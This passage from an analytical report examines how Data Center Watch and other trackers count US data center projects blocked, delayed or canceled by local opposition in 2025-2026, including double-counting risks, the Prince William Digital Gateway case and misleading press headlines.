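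The first report's total greatly overstates how much investment opponents have stopped, because delayed projects make up 72% of it. Dropping the two delayed projects that already had local approval, in Powhatan County and Santa Clara, would cut the total by only about $3 billion.

Replacement projects matter more because Tract's $14 billion is 79% of the blocked value, and the region loses little or no investment if the company builds its replacement nearby at about the same cost. The other five blocked projects are worth $3.8 billion, about 6% of the $64 billion headline total. That $3.8 billion includes the full $500 million for DC Blox, even though its second plan is smaller.

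The nearby-site rule could raise a later total further. If opponents also blocked Tract's replacement, Data Center Watch would count about $28 billion for Tract, which may have meant to build only one of the two projects.

The $3.8 billion is a low estimate, because some of the delayed projects could still fail, and opposition can discourage developers from proposing projects. But the true amount stopped by March 2025 was very likely much closer to $3.8 billion than to $64 billion.

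### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Data Center Watch gives two different totals for 2025 in its summary for the second half of that year. The key takeaways list "$152B in potential investment", while the short summary of the same findings lists "at least $156 billion" in disclosed values.

The two figures seem to differ because someone updated one paragraph and not the other. The two phrases could describe different measures, but "potential investment" sounds like the broader one, and it comes with the smaller number. A single late addition or correction could account for the $4 billion gap, since four of the 13 values in the first report are at least that large. The better figure to quote is $156 billion, because Vila was using it by May 2026.

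A discrepancy of under 3% doesn't change the overall findings for 2025, but it shows that these totals are less exact than they look. Press reports sometimes round them further. S&P Global, for instance, reported the $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025 as an estimated $100 billion.

Data Center Watch has not publicly explained how it values projects for 2026. On its first-quarter page, it describes the 75 projects as "worth approximately $130 billion" but does not explain the figure. TechSpot reports the $68 billion for the second quarter without explaining where it comes from, and the group's September newsletter contains nothing on valuation.

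Data Center Watch probably still adds up disclosed values, although it changed its wording from "at least" to "approximately". The change is more likely loose wording than a new method, since the group also called the $98 billion "estimated" in 2025. "At least" suits a sum of disclosed values because the sum leaves out every project without one. "Approximately" would fit better if the analysts had started to estimate the missing values, and in that case the 2026 totals would not be comparable with the older ones.

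It is also unclear how many of the 75 and 45 projects have a disclosed value. In the first report, dividing the total by all 16 projects gives an average of $4 billion, but dividing it by the 13 with a disclosed value gives $5 billion. If the 2026 lists have similar gaps, dividing their totals by the number of projects will understate the average project's value.

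## The first and second quarters of 2026 compared

Data Center Watch counted 30 fewer disrupted projects in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, and the combined value of disrupted projects fell by nearly half. Its list of opposition groups barely changed.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted projects | At least 75 | 45 | −40% |
| Disclosed value | About $130 billion | $68 billion | −48% |
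| Average per counted project | $1.73 billion | $1.51 billion | −13% |
| Opposition groups | 833 | 843 | +1% |
| States with groups | 49 | 49 | None |

Most of the $62 billion fall in value comes from the drop in the number of projects, from 75 to 45. At the first quarter's average, 45 projects would be worth $78 billion, so the lower count accounts for about $52 billion of the fall and the lower average for the other $10 billion. The split depends a little on the order of the calculation. If the second quarter's average is applied to 75 projects instead, the count accounts for about $45 billion and the average for $17 billion.

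### The missing split between blocked and delayed

The split between blocked and delayed projects is not public for either quarter, so the number of projects that opponents stopped for good could have risen even though the total fell. For example, if the analysts labeled 20 of the 75 projects "blocked" in the first quarter and 25 of the 45 in the second, the second quarter was worse for developers despite its lower total.

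Press coverage doesn't settle the question. Data Center Watch's September newsletter lists articles including one from Bloomberg with "disrupted" in the headline and one from the Los Angeles Times that describes the $68 billion of projects as "on hold".

There is only weak evidence of how many of the first quarter's 75 disruptions were cancellations. In May 2026, Fortune reported that more than 20 projects had been canceled in that quarter, compared with 25 in all of 2025, but it didn't name the source of the count. If those figures cover roughly the same projects as Data Center Watch's, cancellations made up about half of the disruptions in 2025 and perhaps 30% in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the 75 were delays. But the two counts may use different rules, and some projects that were only delayed as of March have probably been canceled since.

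### Both quarters against 2025

| Period | Projects | Disclosed value | Average per counted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Rest of 2025 | 28 | $58 billion | $2.1 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

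The row for the rest of 2025 is a subtraction, which assumes that the analysts didn't later revise their figures for the spring.

The second quarter of 2026 had more than twice as many disrupted projects as the same period a year earlier, but their total value was 31% lower. Opposition can therefore appear to be growing or shrinking, depending on which figure someone cites. The count is the better guide to how many communities are blocking or delaying projects, because one or two huge campuses can dominate the dollar total.

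The second quarter of 2026 looks weak mainly because the first was so high. Gizmodo quotes NBC News as saying that the first quarter had the most disruptions of any three months since tracking began in 2023. The second quarter has the next-highest count, since the three quarters of 2025 other than the spring had 28 projects combined, and none of them can have had more than that. By value, it ranks third, behind the first quarter of 2026 and the spring of 2025.

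The average value per project has fallen steeply since the spring of 2025. Opponents may now be opposing smaller projects, or the analysts may have become better at finding them. The lists may also include more projects with no disclosed value. Vila told Rogelberg that development has spread from established markets such as Northern Virginia into rural areas, where residents have little experience with large data centers. This spread would produce more disputes in more places, but it doesn't explain why the projects would be cheaper.

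### Whether the first quarter matched all of 2025

In its summary for the first quarter, Data Center Watch said the disruptions were "roughly matching the scale of all of 2025 in just three months". That is roughly right for value, since the quarter's $130 billion is 17% below the $156 billion for 2025. But it understates the number of projects, which at 75 was 56% more than the 48 that Vila gave for 2025.

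The group probably meant value. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) compares the $130 billion with a 2025 total of $156 billion, which it attributes to the first-quarter report.

Other coverage did not clearly separate the two measures. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, gives both figures and says that they match all of 2025. According to the headline on Rogelberg's article, setbacks in the first three months of 2026 "have already exceeded last year's", which is true of the count but not of the value.

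A fairer comparison is with an average quarter of 2025, which had 12 disrupted projects worth $39 billion. The first quarter of 2026 had about six times as many projects and more than three times the value. The second quarter had nearly four times as many projects and 1.7 times the value. Some of that growth probably comes from a wider search.

### The share of projects disrupted

For late March to June 2025, Data Center Watch reported that 66% of the protested projects it tracked were blocked or delayed. For the second quarter of 2026, TechSpot gives Data Center Watch's figure as more than half of the newly tracked large projects. The two figures don't establish a trend because they are shares of different groups of projects.

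These percentages have different bases. The 2025 base was the 30 projects that opposition groups were targeting, so every project in it had organized opponents. The 2026 base was the large projects that Data Center Watch had newly begun to track, and some of those may have had no opponents. The 2026 base must contain fewer than 90 projects, since 45 is more than half of it.

If, for example, the group began tracking 80 large projects in the second quarter of 2026 and 60 of them drew protests, the 45 disrupted projects would be 56% of the newly tracked projects but 75% of the protested ones. Opponents could therefore have become more successful since 2025 even though the published share looks lower.

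The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects* makes the two figures look more alike than they are, because it describes the 2025 share as two-thirds of all the projects Data Center Watch was tracking. That would be correct if every tracked project had drawn protests, but the group's phrase "tracked protested projects" suggests that some had not.

Neither figure measures the chance that a typical American data center proposal will be blocked or delayed. Calculating that would require counting every proposal in the country, including small ones and those that nobody noticed until construction began. There is also no public share for the first quarter of 2026, which would help most in explaining the fall.

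### Opposition groups and petitions

Data Center Watch listed 188 opposition groups by the end of June 2025, 396 by the end of that year, and 833 by the end of March 2026. The list had a net gain of 437 groups in the first quarter of 2026 but only 10 in the second, which brought the total to 843.

Organizing could really have slowed that much, but such a sudden slowdown would be odd. The analysts may have spent the first quarter finding groups that had existed for months, then run out of easy ones to add. They may also remove groups that become inactive. Data Center Watch describes the 833 as "active", and if it applies the same test to the 843, many new groups could have formed while others dropped off the list.

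Petition signatures kept rising quickly. The group counted more than 235,000 in the first quarter, nearly as many as in the whole second half of 2025. In the second quarter, the Tennessee petition alone drew more than twice the first-quarter total. TechSpot reports that the petition made up more than one-third of all signatures collected on Change.org in the period, presumably counting only data center petitions.

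If the Tennessee petition accounted for between a third and 40% of the signatures, the total was roughly 1.25 million to 1.5 million, and the other petitions gathered at least 750,000. Even 750,000 is more than three times the first-quarter total, so the Tennessee petition doesn't explain all of the growth, provided the group counted signatures the same way in both quarters.

Signatures are a poor predictor of disrupted projects, since signatures rose at least about fivefold while the number of disrupted projects fell by 40%. Anyone with an internet connection can sign a petition, and a county board has little reason to worry about people who can't vote in the county. A petition with half a million signatures probably shows that a dispute has become national news, but a few hundred residents at a hearing may do more to change the vote.

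### Possible reasons for the fall

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the quarters. If each disruption had been equally likely to fall in either quarter, a split at least as uneven as 75 to 45 would occur less than 1% of the time. But this calculation assumes that disruptions are independent, and a single moratorium can hold up several projects. Such clusters make uneven splits more common, so chance could account for part of the difference.

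Developers may have lost fewer fights in the second quarter than in the first. TechRadar claims in a headline that developers are fighting back and "already finding victory", and Fortune gives the example of Saline, Michigan, where construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it. Neither is evidence about the second quarter in particular, and one victory doesn't establish a rate. Opponents still disrupted more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter. The equivalent share for the first quarter is missing, so we can't tell whether developers did better.

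Developers may also have avoided places where they expected opposition. A company that has watched others lose rezoning votes can look for land that already has the right zoning, or for a county that wants the tax revenue. In its September newsletter, Data Center Watch links to an article on developers reconsidering Florida because of local opposition. If many companies did this in the spring, the count of blocked and delayed projects would fall because opposition had worked. No public figure shows how many large projects developers proposed in each quarter, so it is hard to tell how much this mattered.

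A few very large projects could explain the first quarter's higher average but not its higher count. Removing a single $18 billion project would lower the first quarter's average to the second quarter's level but still leave a count of 74. The Digital Gateway in Virginia is larger than $18 billion. A few giant campuses could also account for much of the fall in dollars, but checking this would require the paid project lists.

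Some proposals are now so large that one of them could reverse the comparison. Rogelberg mentions a $100 billion project in Utah backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary. The second quarter's 45 projects total $68 billion, so they can't include it at that value. Adding it would have put the second quarter's total well above the first's.

The legislative calendar is another possible explanation. State lawmakers filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and Data Center Watch found proposals for statewide moratoria in 14 states. A developer might wait to see whether its state would ban the project or remove a tax break, and the analysts could count that wait as a delay. Many of these proposals then failed. An article from the University of Florida reports that proposals were defeated in New Hampshire and Wisconsin, and that Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a pause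 on data centers over 20 MW. Some developers could then have resumed work.

The legislative calendar probably explains only a small part of the drop, because the local boards that decide most projects meet all year. Thirty statehouses still introduced or adopted measures on data centers in the second quarter, according to TechSpot. Many legislatures finish their sessions in spring every year, yet the spring of 2025 had 20 of that year's 48 disrupted projects, well above the quarterly average.

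### Moratoria with no project to count

A moratorium adds nothing to the count when there is no project to block. If enough places adopt moratoriums early, the count could fall even as opposition becomes more effective.

Data Center Watch's September newsletter describes such early action as a new phase in data center politics and gives five recent examples. Only two are from the second quarter. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on June 16 after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new construction for 18 months on June 30. The other three are from August, and one, in Jefferson, Texas, was a resolution opposing data centers rather than a moratorium.

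These two moratoria came too late to change the second-quarter count much. A project usually takes months to go from application to defeat, and Natelli's proposal in Apex, North Carolina, took about six. A moratorium would have had to pass in the winter or earlier to prevent many of the disputes that would otherwise have reached a decisive point between April and June. Some did pass early enough, but there is no public count of them or of the projects they deterred.

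Moratoria can also raise the count if they pass after developers have proposed projects. Seattle's one-year pause affected several proposed projects, according to Techstrong IT, and each could count as delayed if it was large enough for Data Center Watch to track. A moratorium that passes before developers propose projects prevents such entries.

The early kind will probably matter more in later editions. Places that adopted moratoria in summer 2026 will have few disputes over particular projects until the bans expire, and voters may add more restrictions. Data Center Watch reports that 17 data center ballot measures advanced during the 2026 election cycle, on issues such as zoning, noise and voter approval of new projects.

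### Changes in tracking

Some of the fall may come from how the analysts work. Their list of opposition groups more than doubled in the first quarter, and each newly found group could lead them to a project they had missed. If some of those projects had been in trouble since 2025, the first-quarter count would include a one-time backlog. The list barely grew in the second quarter, which fits this explanation well.

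There is no direct proof that the first-quarter count included a backlog of earlier disruptions. The research timeline for the first-quarter edition is January to March, and the analysts may have checked that every disruption fell within those months. But "delayed" has no fixed start date, so a project stuck since the autumn could easily enter the count in February. A backlog seems at least as likely as any of the other explanations, and it would make the second quarter the more normal of the two.

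Read literally, TechSpot's description of the 45 projects means that the group began tracking all of them in the second quarter. The count would then leave out a project that the group had followed since January but that first ran into trouble in May. If the first-quarter count had no such limit, the two numbers would measure different things. TechSpot's sentence may just be loosely worded, and the paid report should make the counting rule clear.

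The group also began covering opposition in other countries this year, which may have left its analysts less time for American projects. Lack of time after the quarter ended is a less likely cause, because the group took about two weeks longer to publish the second-quarter edition than the first-quarter one.

### A structural shift or a spike

In September, Data Center Watch published a count that was 40% lower than its count for the first quarter. In June it had called the first quarter a structural shift rather than a spike, and it gave three reasons: communities had learned how to fight data centers, state legislatures had made regulation less predictable, and the number of opposition groups had more than doubled.

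Vila told Bloomberg in reply that the numbers of groups and petition signatures were still growing. The published figures are consistent with this, although a net gain of 10 groups is very small. But groups and signatures measure opponents' effort, while the June claim was based on a record number of disrupted projects. Vila's comment doesn't explain why that number fell.

The second-quarter count still gives some support to Data Center Watch's claim that something lasting had changed. After a temporary spike, the count should return to near its old level, but 45 projects is far above the 2025 average of 12 per quarter. The dollar figures support the claim less, since $68 billion is below the total for the spring of 2025. Disruptions have probably become much more common than they were in 2025, but the first quarter was probably also unusually high, perhaps because of a backlog, so Data Center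 Watch was wrong to dismiss the possibility of a spike.

Early reports on the third quarter don't suggest that opposition is fading. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that $64 billion of planned investment was halted between July and September. This happens to match the total in Data Center Watch's first report, but it covers a different period and only cancellations, so it can't be added to Data Center Watch's quarterly counts of 75 and 45. A third-quarter count from Data Center Watch would be a better test. A count near 45 or higher would suggest a lasting shift. A count close to 12 would suggest that the first half of 2026 was a spike, unless early moratoria had kept many projects from being proposed.

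## Where the total of roughly 120 projects comes from

The total of roughly 120 disrupted projects reported in September 2026 matches the sum of Data Center Watch's counts for the first two quarters, 75 and 45. The disclosed values, $130 billion and $68 billion, add up to $198 billion.

Both sums are approximate. The group counted "at least" 75 projects in the first quarter, so the total should also be "at least" 120. 凤凰网's *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's story, gives the second-quarter count as "about 45", so that number may be rounded. If the group rounded the first quarter's value to the nearest $10 billion, the true total could be from about $193 billion to $203 billion, so "nearly $200 billion" is a better description than "$198 billion".

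### Who added the quarters together

It is unclear who published the total first. Data Center Watch announced its second-quarter edition in a September 24 newsletter, but gave neither 120 projects nor $198 billion in its own text. The newsletter's list of press mentions includes a headline that begins "Nearly $200 Billion Worth of Data Center Projects", so at least one outlet was using the dollar total within three days of Bloomberg's September 21 story.

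A reporter probably calculated the total, since that only requires adding the headline numbers from two editions. 凤凰网's summary of Bloomberg's story gives only second-quarter figures, which is weak evidence that the total came from a source other than Bloomberg. The paid report on the second quarter could also contain a half-year total.

The difference matters because Data Center Watch has the project lists and could avoid counting a project twice if it appears in both quarters, while a reporter with only the headline numbers could not. The reported totals are the sum of the two quarterly counts, so either no project appears in both lists or nobody removed the duplicates.

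The total covers January to June, but readers who see it in a September article as the figure for 2026 "so far" could easily assume it runs to September. A June headline in Ars Technica about projects blocked "so far this year" had the same problem, because its $130 billion figure covered only January to March.

### How a project could count twice

The sum is right only if each quarter's count is limited to newly disrupted projects. For example, if a county postponed its vote on a hypothetical $10 billion data center in February and the developer withdrew the proposal in May, the project would be counted twice unless the second-quarter count excluded projects already disrupted in the first.

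| What each quarter counts | First quarter | Second quarter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects disrupted for the first time | 1 project, $10 billion | Nothing | 1 project, $10 billion |
| Every project with a setback in that quarter | 1 project, $10 billion | 1 project, $10 billion | 2 projects, $20 billion |

Counting only each project's first disruption allows the quarterly counts to be added together, but it doesn't show how disputes end. The invented project would count as delayed in the first quarter, and its withdrawal in May would not appear in the second-quarter count. Counting every setback better shows how much happened in a quarter, but those counts can't be added together because a project could be counted more than once.

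The group could also count every project that is still held up each quarter, even if nothing new has happened to it. This would inflate a running total the most. Seattle's one-year moratorium affects five proposed projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. A year spans at least four quarterly editions, so those five projects could add 20 or more to a running total if they were all large enough to track.

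At least 75 different projects were disrupted between January and June, because the first-quarter list had that many. If a third of the second quarter's 45 projects were also on that list, the correct total would be 105.

Data Center Watch doesn't explain its counting rule on its free pages. On its first-quarter page, it describes the 75 projects as blocked or delayed "in a single quarter", which fits either rule in the table.

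The total of 120 probably contains few duplicates. The main evidence is one sentence in a TechSpot news article, which reports that the group began tracking all 45 projects in the second quarter. If that is right, none of them can have been on the first-quarter list, and 120 is correct. Vila's totals for 2023 and 2024 also seem to assign each project to a single year, even though some disputes lasted longer. This is weaker evidence, because duplicates are easy to remove from a yearly list afterward, and the analysts may not do the same between quarterly editions.

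The rule that counts a replacement at a nearby site as a separate project could also inflate the total. It is unclear whether a project blocked in March and revived in June would appear in both quarters.

### Projects that have since resumed

If no project was counted twice, 120 is the number of projects disrupted at some point in the first half of 2026. It would be the number stalled now only if none of those projects had since won approval or resumed and no other projects were stalled.

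Some of the projects have probably resumed, since a county can approve a project a month after deferring it, and a moratorium can expire. AI companies have also begun filing lawsuits in response to the opposition, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. If a developer won its case and resumed work, its project would no longer count as stalled, but it would still count as disrupted during the half-year.

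In its first report, Data Center Watch kept projects on its delayed list after they won approval. Four of the report's 16 projects were listed as delayed after elected officials had voted for them, although two of the four, in Fort Worth and Fairfax County, needed further approvals.

If two to four of every 16 projects in the 2026 total have recovered in the same way, 15 to 30 of the 120 are no longer stalled. This estimate is rough because the first report covered a longer period and its projects had more time to win approval.

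A current total would also have to include projects disrupted before 2026 that never recovered, and those disrupted since June. So the number of stalled projects could be higher or lower than 120.

### The Prince William Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway, the largest project in the first report, shows how much the counting rule matters. QTS and Compass Datacenters planned the campus for Prince William County, Virginia. The plan included 37 data centers and 14 electrical substations (Broadband Breakfast, *Yearslong Data Center Dispute Heads to Virginia Supreme Court*, 2026). The 2,100-acre site is next to Manassas National Battlefield Park (Soisson, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*, 2026).

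The idea for the Digital Gateway dates from late 2020, when landowners who wanted to sell to data center developers approached county board members, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026). The county changed its comprehensive plan, which guides future land use, in November 2022 and approved the rezonings in December 2023.

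Data Center Watch's first report listed the project as delayed, at $24.7 billion. A county judge had dismissed one lawsuit against the rezonings in October 2024, but the plaintiffs had appealed. As of March 2025, the developers still had their rezonings and a reasonable chance of keeping them.

In August 2025, Judge Kimberly Irving of the county's circuit court sided with 12 residents who had challenged the project's rezonings, and the Virginia Court of Appeals upheld her ruling on March 31, 2026, according to Andrews (2026), in *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project*. All three rezonings were invalid from the start because the county had not followed the rules for notifying the public and advertising its hearings, according to the law firm Williams Mullen in *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026).

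The county's board of supervisors then voted unanimously not to appeal, according to *A Win for Historic Manassas Battlefield and Nearby Residents* by the American Battlefield Trust, one of the groups that had challenged the project. QTS appealed to the Virginia Supreme Court without the county. On July 2, it announced that it had terminated the project and withdrawn its filings, according to Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026). The withdrawn appeal was QTS's last, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

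Under the 2025 definitions, the Gateway remained "delayed" for the whole first half of 2026, because QTS was still fighting for its rezonings. It became "blocked" two days after the second quarter ended.

If Data Center Watch counts only newly disrupted projects, the Gateway belongs only in the first report. The $198 billion would then exclude it, even though it was stalled throughout those six months and lost its most important court case in that time. Its termination wouldn't add to the third-quarter count either, although it was the largest project in the first report.

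If the group counts every setback, it could have counted the Gateway in both the first and second quarters of 2026. The appeals court ruled on the last day of the first quarter, and the county gave up its defense of the rezonings in the second. Removing the duplicate would lower the count from 120 to 119, but it would cut the dollar total by 12%, to about $173 billion.

The free summaries don't include project lists, so it is unclear whether any later edition lists the project. The second-quarter figures are weak evidence that the Gateway isn't among the 45. If it were, the other 44 projects would total about $43 billion, or roughly $1 billion each, a low average compared with earlier periods. But the average could also be that low if many of the projects' values were undisclosed.

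The site could return to the count. All Virginia News reported at the end of November that the courts voided the rezonings but left the change to the comprehensive plan in place. A developer could apply for new rezonings under that plan, which still favors data centers there, and the county could give proper notice this time. If QTS applied, the group would classify the Gateway as "delayed" again under its rule for revived projects. A proposal from another company might count as a new project.

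### How headlines changed the figures

Some headlines shorten "blocked or delayed" to "blocked". Tom's Hardware goes further, describing the first quarter's projects as "successfully blocked" in its headline, although the article includes delayed projects. A reader who added that headline's $130 billion to the $68 billion in Uko's headline for the same site would conclude that opponents had stopped $198 billion of construction in six months.

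The amount stopped for good is almost certainly much lower. In the first report, six of the 16 projects were blocked, accounting for 28% of the value. If the same shares held for the first half of 2026, opponents would have blocked 45 of the 120 projects, worth about $55 billion. The real split could be quite different, but only an extreme one would justify the headlines.

This habit predates the 2026 figures. The Decoder used "blocks" in its headline about the $98 billion of projects disrupted in the second quarter of 2025, but gave the full phrase in the article.

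Other headlines make the opposite mistake, implying that all of the projects might still go ahead, including those whose developers have given up. The Los Angeles Times described the second quarter's $68 billion as "on hold", and 凤凰网 used 搁置, which means much the same, in its headline.

TechRadar and Fortune (2026) both use "cancelled or delayed", which keeps the two groups separate and is less misleading. But "cancelled" suggests that the developer has dropped its plans, and a project can count as blocked because a local authority refused a permit, even if the developer still wants to build. Fortune also changed the value from "approximately" $130 billion to "more than" $130 billion, which turns an estimate into a minimum.

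Ars Technica's headline also narrows the cause to "protests". Data Center Watch attributes the setbacks to local opposition, which includes lawsuits, petitions and pressure on elected officials. The Digital Gateway, for example, drew many protesters, but the court voided its rezonings because of faulty public notices.

The period covered has also changed in at least one case. The Tom's Hardware article has "first four months" of 2026 in its web address but three months in its headline. Web addresses often keep the wording of an earlier headline, so the site probably corrected a mistake. Spreading 75 projects over four months instead of three lowers the rate from 25 a month to about 19, which makes the drop to 15 a month in the second quarter look smaller than it was. It also puts April in both periods, so a reader who added the 45 projects from April to June would seem to be counting that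 month twice.

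## How other trackers count, and how much is still being built

Heatmap Pro, the market intelligence service of the energy and climate publication Heatmap News, counted 25 canceled data center projects in 2025. Data Center Watch counted 48 as blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro counts only projects canceled after local opposition, so its total would be lower even if both groups knew of the same disputes.

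### Cancellations after local opposition

Heatmap Pro finds cancellations by continuously surveying public officials, regulatory filings and local media. It counted two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025 (Smolaks, 2026, *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows*). The 25 projects would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

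Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports at least 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, a quarterly record. The canceled projects were worth more than $41.7 billion and totaled at least 3.5 GW. Fortune (2026) published matching cancellation counts in May without naming a source, so they almost certainly came from Heatmap Pro.

Heatmap Pro and Data Center Watch have different lists of projects. Heatmap Pro counted two cancellations for 2023, while Data Center Watch counted only one disrupted project of any kind that year. Data Center Watch must have missed a project, left it out as too small, or assigned it to another year.

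The largest cancellation Heatmap Pro counted in the first quarter was Project Jarvis, a 1 GW campus near Port St. Lucie, Florida, worth up to $13.5 billion. A planning board voted against it in October 2025, and its developers withdrew their application in February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed regulating AI. The project could account for nearly a third of the quarter's canceled value, so Heatmap Pro's dollar totals, like Data Center Watch's, depend on a few giant sites. Heatmap Pro also has to judge why a project was canceled, as Data Center Watch does, since these developers withdrew after both a local defeat and a state proposal.

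In October, Heatmap Pro reported that at least $260 billion of investment had been canceled in 2026, about $130 billion of it between July and September (Heatmap News, *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). That leaves about $130 billion for January to June. Data Center Watch's blocked and delayed projects for the same six months add up to $198 billion.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Subtracting the first quarter's $41.7 billion leaves about $88 billion of cancellations in the second quarter, but Data Center Watch counted only $68 billion in blocked and delayed projects together. Heatmap Pro may have raised its first-quarter figure, since the October totals come from a new survey of public records and financial information. It may also have found projects that Data Center Watch missed, or valued the same projects more highly.

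If Heatmap Pro is right, opponents stopped far more investment in the first half of 2026 than the roughly $55 billion implied by the split in Data Center Watch's first report. Heatmap Pro thinks even its own total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose a planned investment. The total also leaves out some projects stalled by state moratoria, such as those in Texas.

### The $64 billion estimate for the third quarter

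The estimate that $64 billion of planned investment was halted between July and September comes from Relae, a climate solutions company still called Carbon Direct in July. Johnson reports that Relae found community opposition stopped 16 projects in the quarter, up from seven a year earlier. According to McLaren, local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

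Relae's $64 billion covers only stopped projects, while Data Center Watch's $68 billion also includes delayed ones, so the similar totals don't show that disruption barely changed between the second and third quarters. Relae counted 16 projects, worth an average of $4 billion each, and Data Center Watch counted 45, worth an average of $1.5 billion. Including delays would presumably have raised Relae's total, though nobody can tell by how much.

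Heatmap Pro's $130 billion is much more comparable, since it covers the same three months and also counts only cancellations after local opposition, but it is still twice Relae's figure. Because trackers with similar rules can differ this much on dollars, small differences between trackers are meaningless.

Relae's earlier work used a broader category. Carbon Direct (2026) described 46 projects in 20 states as "publicly delayed or canceled" between January 2024 and May 2026, with $170 billion of investment "blocked, withdrawn, or stalled". But the summary of Carbon Direct's white paper, *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), treats the whole amount as canceled. Headlines make the same change to Data Center Watch's figures, but Carbon Direct made it in its own report.

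The project counts don't quite match either. Carbon Direct's website lists six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in 2026 by May 15, at least 51 in total, but its map shows 46 projects. The 2024 and 2025 counts are the same as Heatmap Pro's, so Carbon Direct probably borrowed the yearly counts and mapped a narrower set of AI projects. The map is public, though, so outsiders can see which projects it includes.

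Johnson's article gives the total withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million. That must be a misprint for $271 billion, since the third quarter alone accounts for $64 billion.

### Capacity that will open late

Sightline Climate, a data intelligence firm, estimates how much of the capacity due to open in a given year will open late for any reason. In February 2026, it estimated that as many as half of the data center projects due that year could be late, according to Axios. About 5 GW was under construction, and up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so most of that 11 GW would have needed to start almost immediately to open on time.

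This estimate includes many delays that have nothing to do with residents. In New Jersey, for instance, the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW of a campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It probably took ten or eleven, because suppliers delivered late and installing the equipment took longer than expected. Under Sightline's approach, that capacity would count as late, but Data Center Watch would have no reason to list it.

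Conversely, a company can withdraw a project without reducing that year's capacity. Natelli withdrew its proposal in Apex, North Carolina, in March 2026 without having received approval, so the project could hardly have opened that year. Sightline's database listed only nine canceled projects in February.

*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports a July estimate by Currence, an energy intelligence firm, that 30% to 50% of the year's large-scale capacity will be late. Currence tracks 777 announced sites above 50 MW, with about 16 GW due in 2026, of which 5 GW is under construction and 11 GW is not. Sightline gave the same numbers in February. Builders surely started or finished something in the five months between, so the July figures most likely repeat Sightline's, although it is unclear how the two firms are connected.

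SemiAnalysis rejects Sightline's "cancelled or delayed" figure altogether. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) criticizes the figure for including so many speculative projects and argues that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 changed in six months by about 1% for data centers that cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other firms build and lease out.

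SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, and a forecast can be wrong even if it hasn't changed. But the objection about speculative projects is sound, because such projects raise the share that opens late even in a year when serious builders are on schedule.

### The methods side by side

| Tracker | Unit | Event counted | Causes included | Period and figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects and dollars | Project blocked or delayed | Local opposition | April to June 2026: 45 projects, $68 billion |
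| Heatmap Pro | Projects, dollars and gigawatts | Project canceled | Local opposition | January to March 2026: at least 20 projects, $41.7 billion, 3.5 GW; July to September: about $130 billion |
| Relae | Projects and dollars | Project denied, zoned out or withdrawn | Community opposition | July to September 2026: 16 projects, $64 billion |
| Sightline Climate | Mainly gigawatts | Capacity opening after its due date | Any, including power and equipment shortages | All of 2026: up to half of about 16 GW |

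Sightline's row is a forecast, while the other three rows describe events that had already happened. The area it covers is also uncertain, because Axios describes the estimate as worldwide, but Knuhtsen and colleagues describe Sightline's base as roughly 12 GW in the United States.

### How cancellations can rise while disruptions fall

A tracker of cancellations records a project when it ends, but a tracker of disruptions may record it months earlier, when it is first disrupted. Project Jarvis, for example, lost its planning vote in October 2025 and ended in February 2026. Heatmap Pro counted it in the first quarter of 2026. If Data Center Watch counts only a project's first disruption, it would have included Project Jarvis in its 2025 total.

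The same lag can move the two counts in opposite directions. In this invented example, the totals for blocked and delayed projects are the real ones, but the split is made up:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Newly disrupted and blocked | 20 | 15 |
| Newly disrupted and delayed | 55 | 30 |
| **Blocked or delayed** | **75** | **45** |
| Delayed earlier, now canceled | 0 | 15 |
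| **All cancellations** | **20** | **30** |

Disruptions fell by 40% from the first quarter to the second while cancellations rose by half, because 15 of the projects delayed in the first quarter failed in the second. The opposition has not weakened, since developers lost more of the existing fights even though fewer new ones began.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. By Heatmap Pro's figures, canceled investment grew from the first quarter to the second, unless the October survey raised the first-quarter figure from $41.7 billion to more than $65 billion. Data Center Watch's dollar total fell by nearly half between the same two quarters. Heatmap Pro also found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were eventually canceled.

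### Construction that has begun

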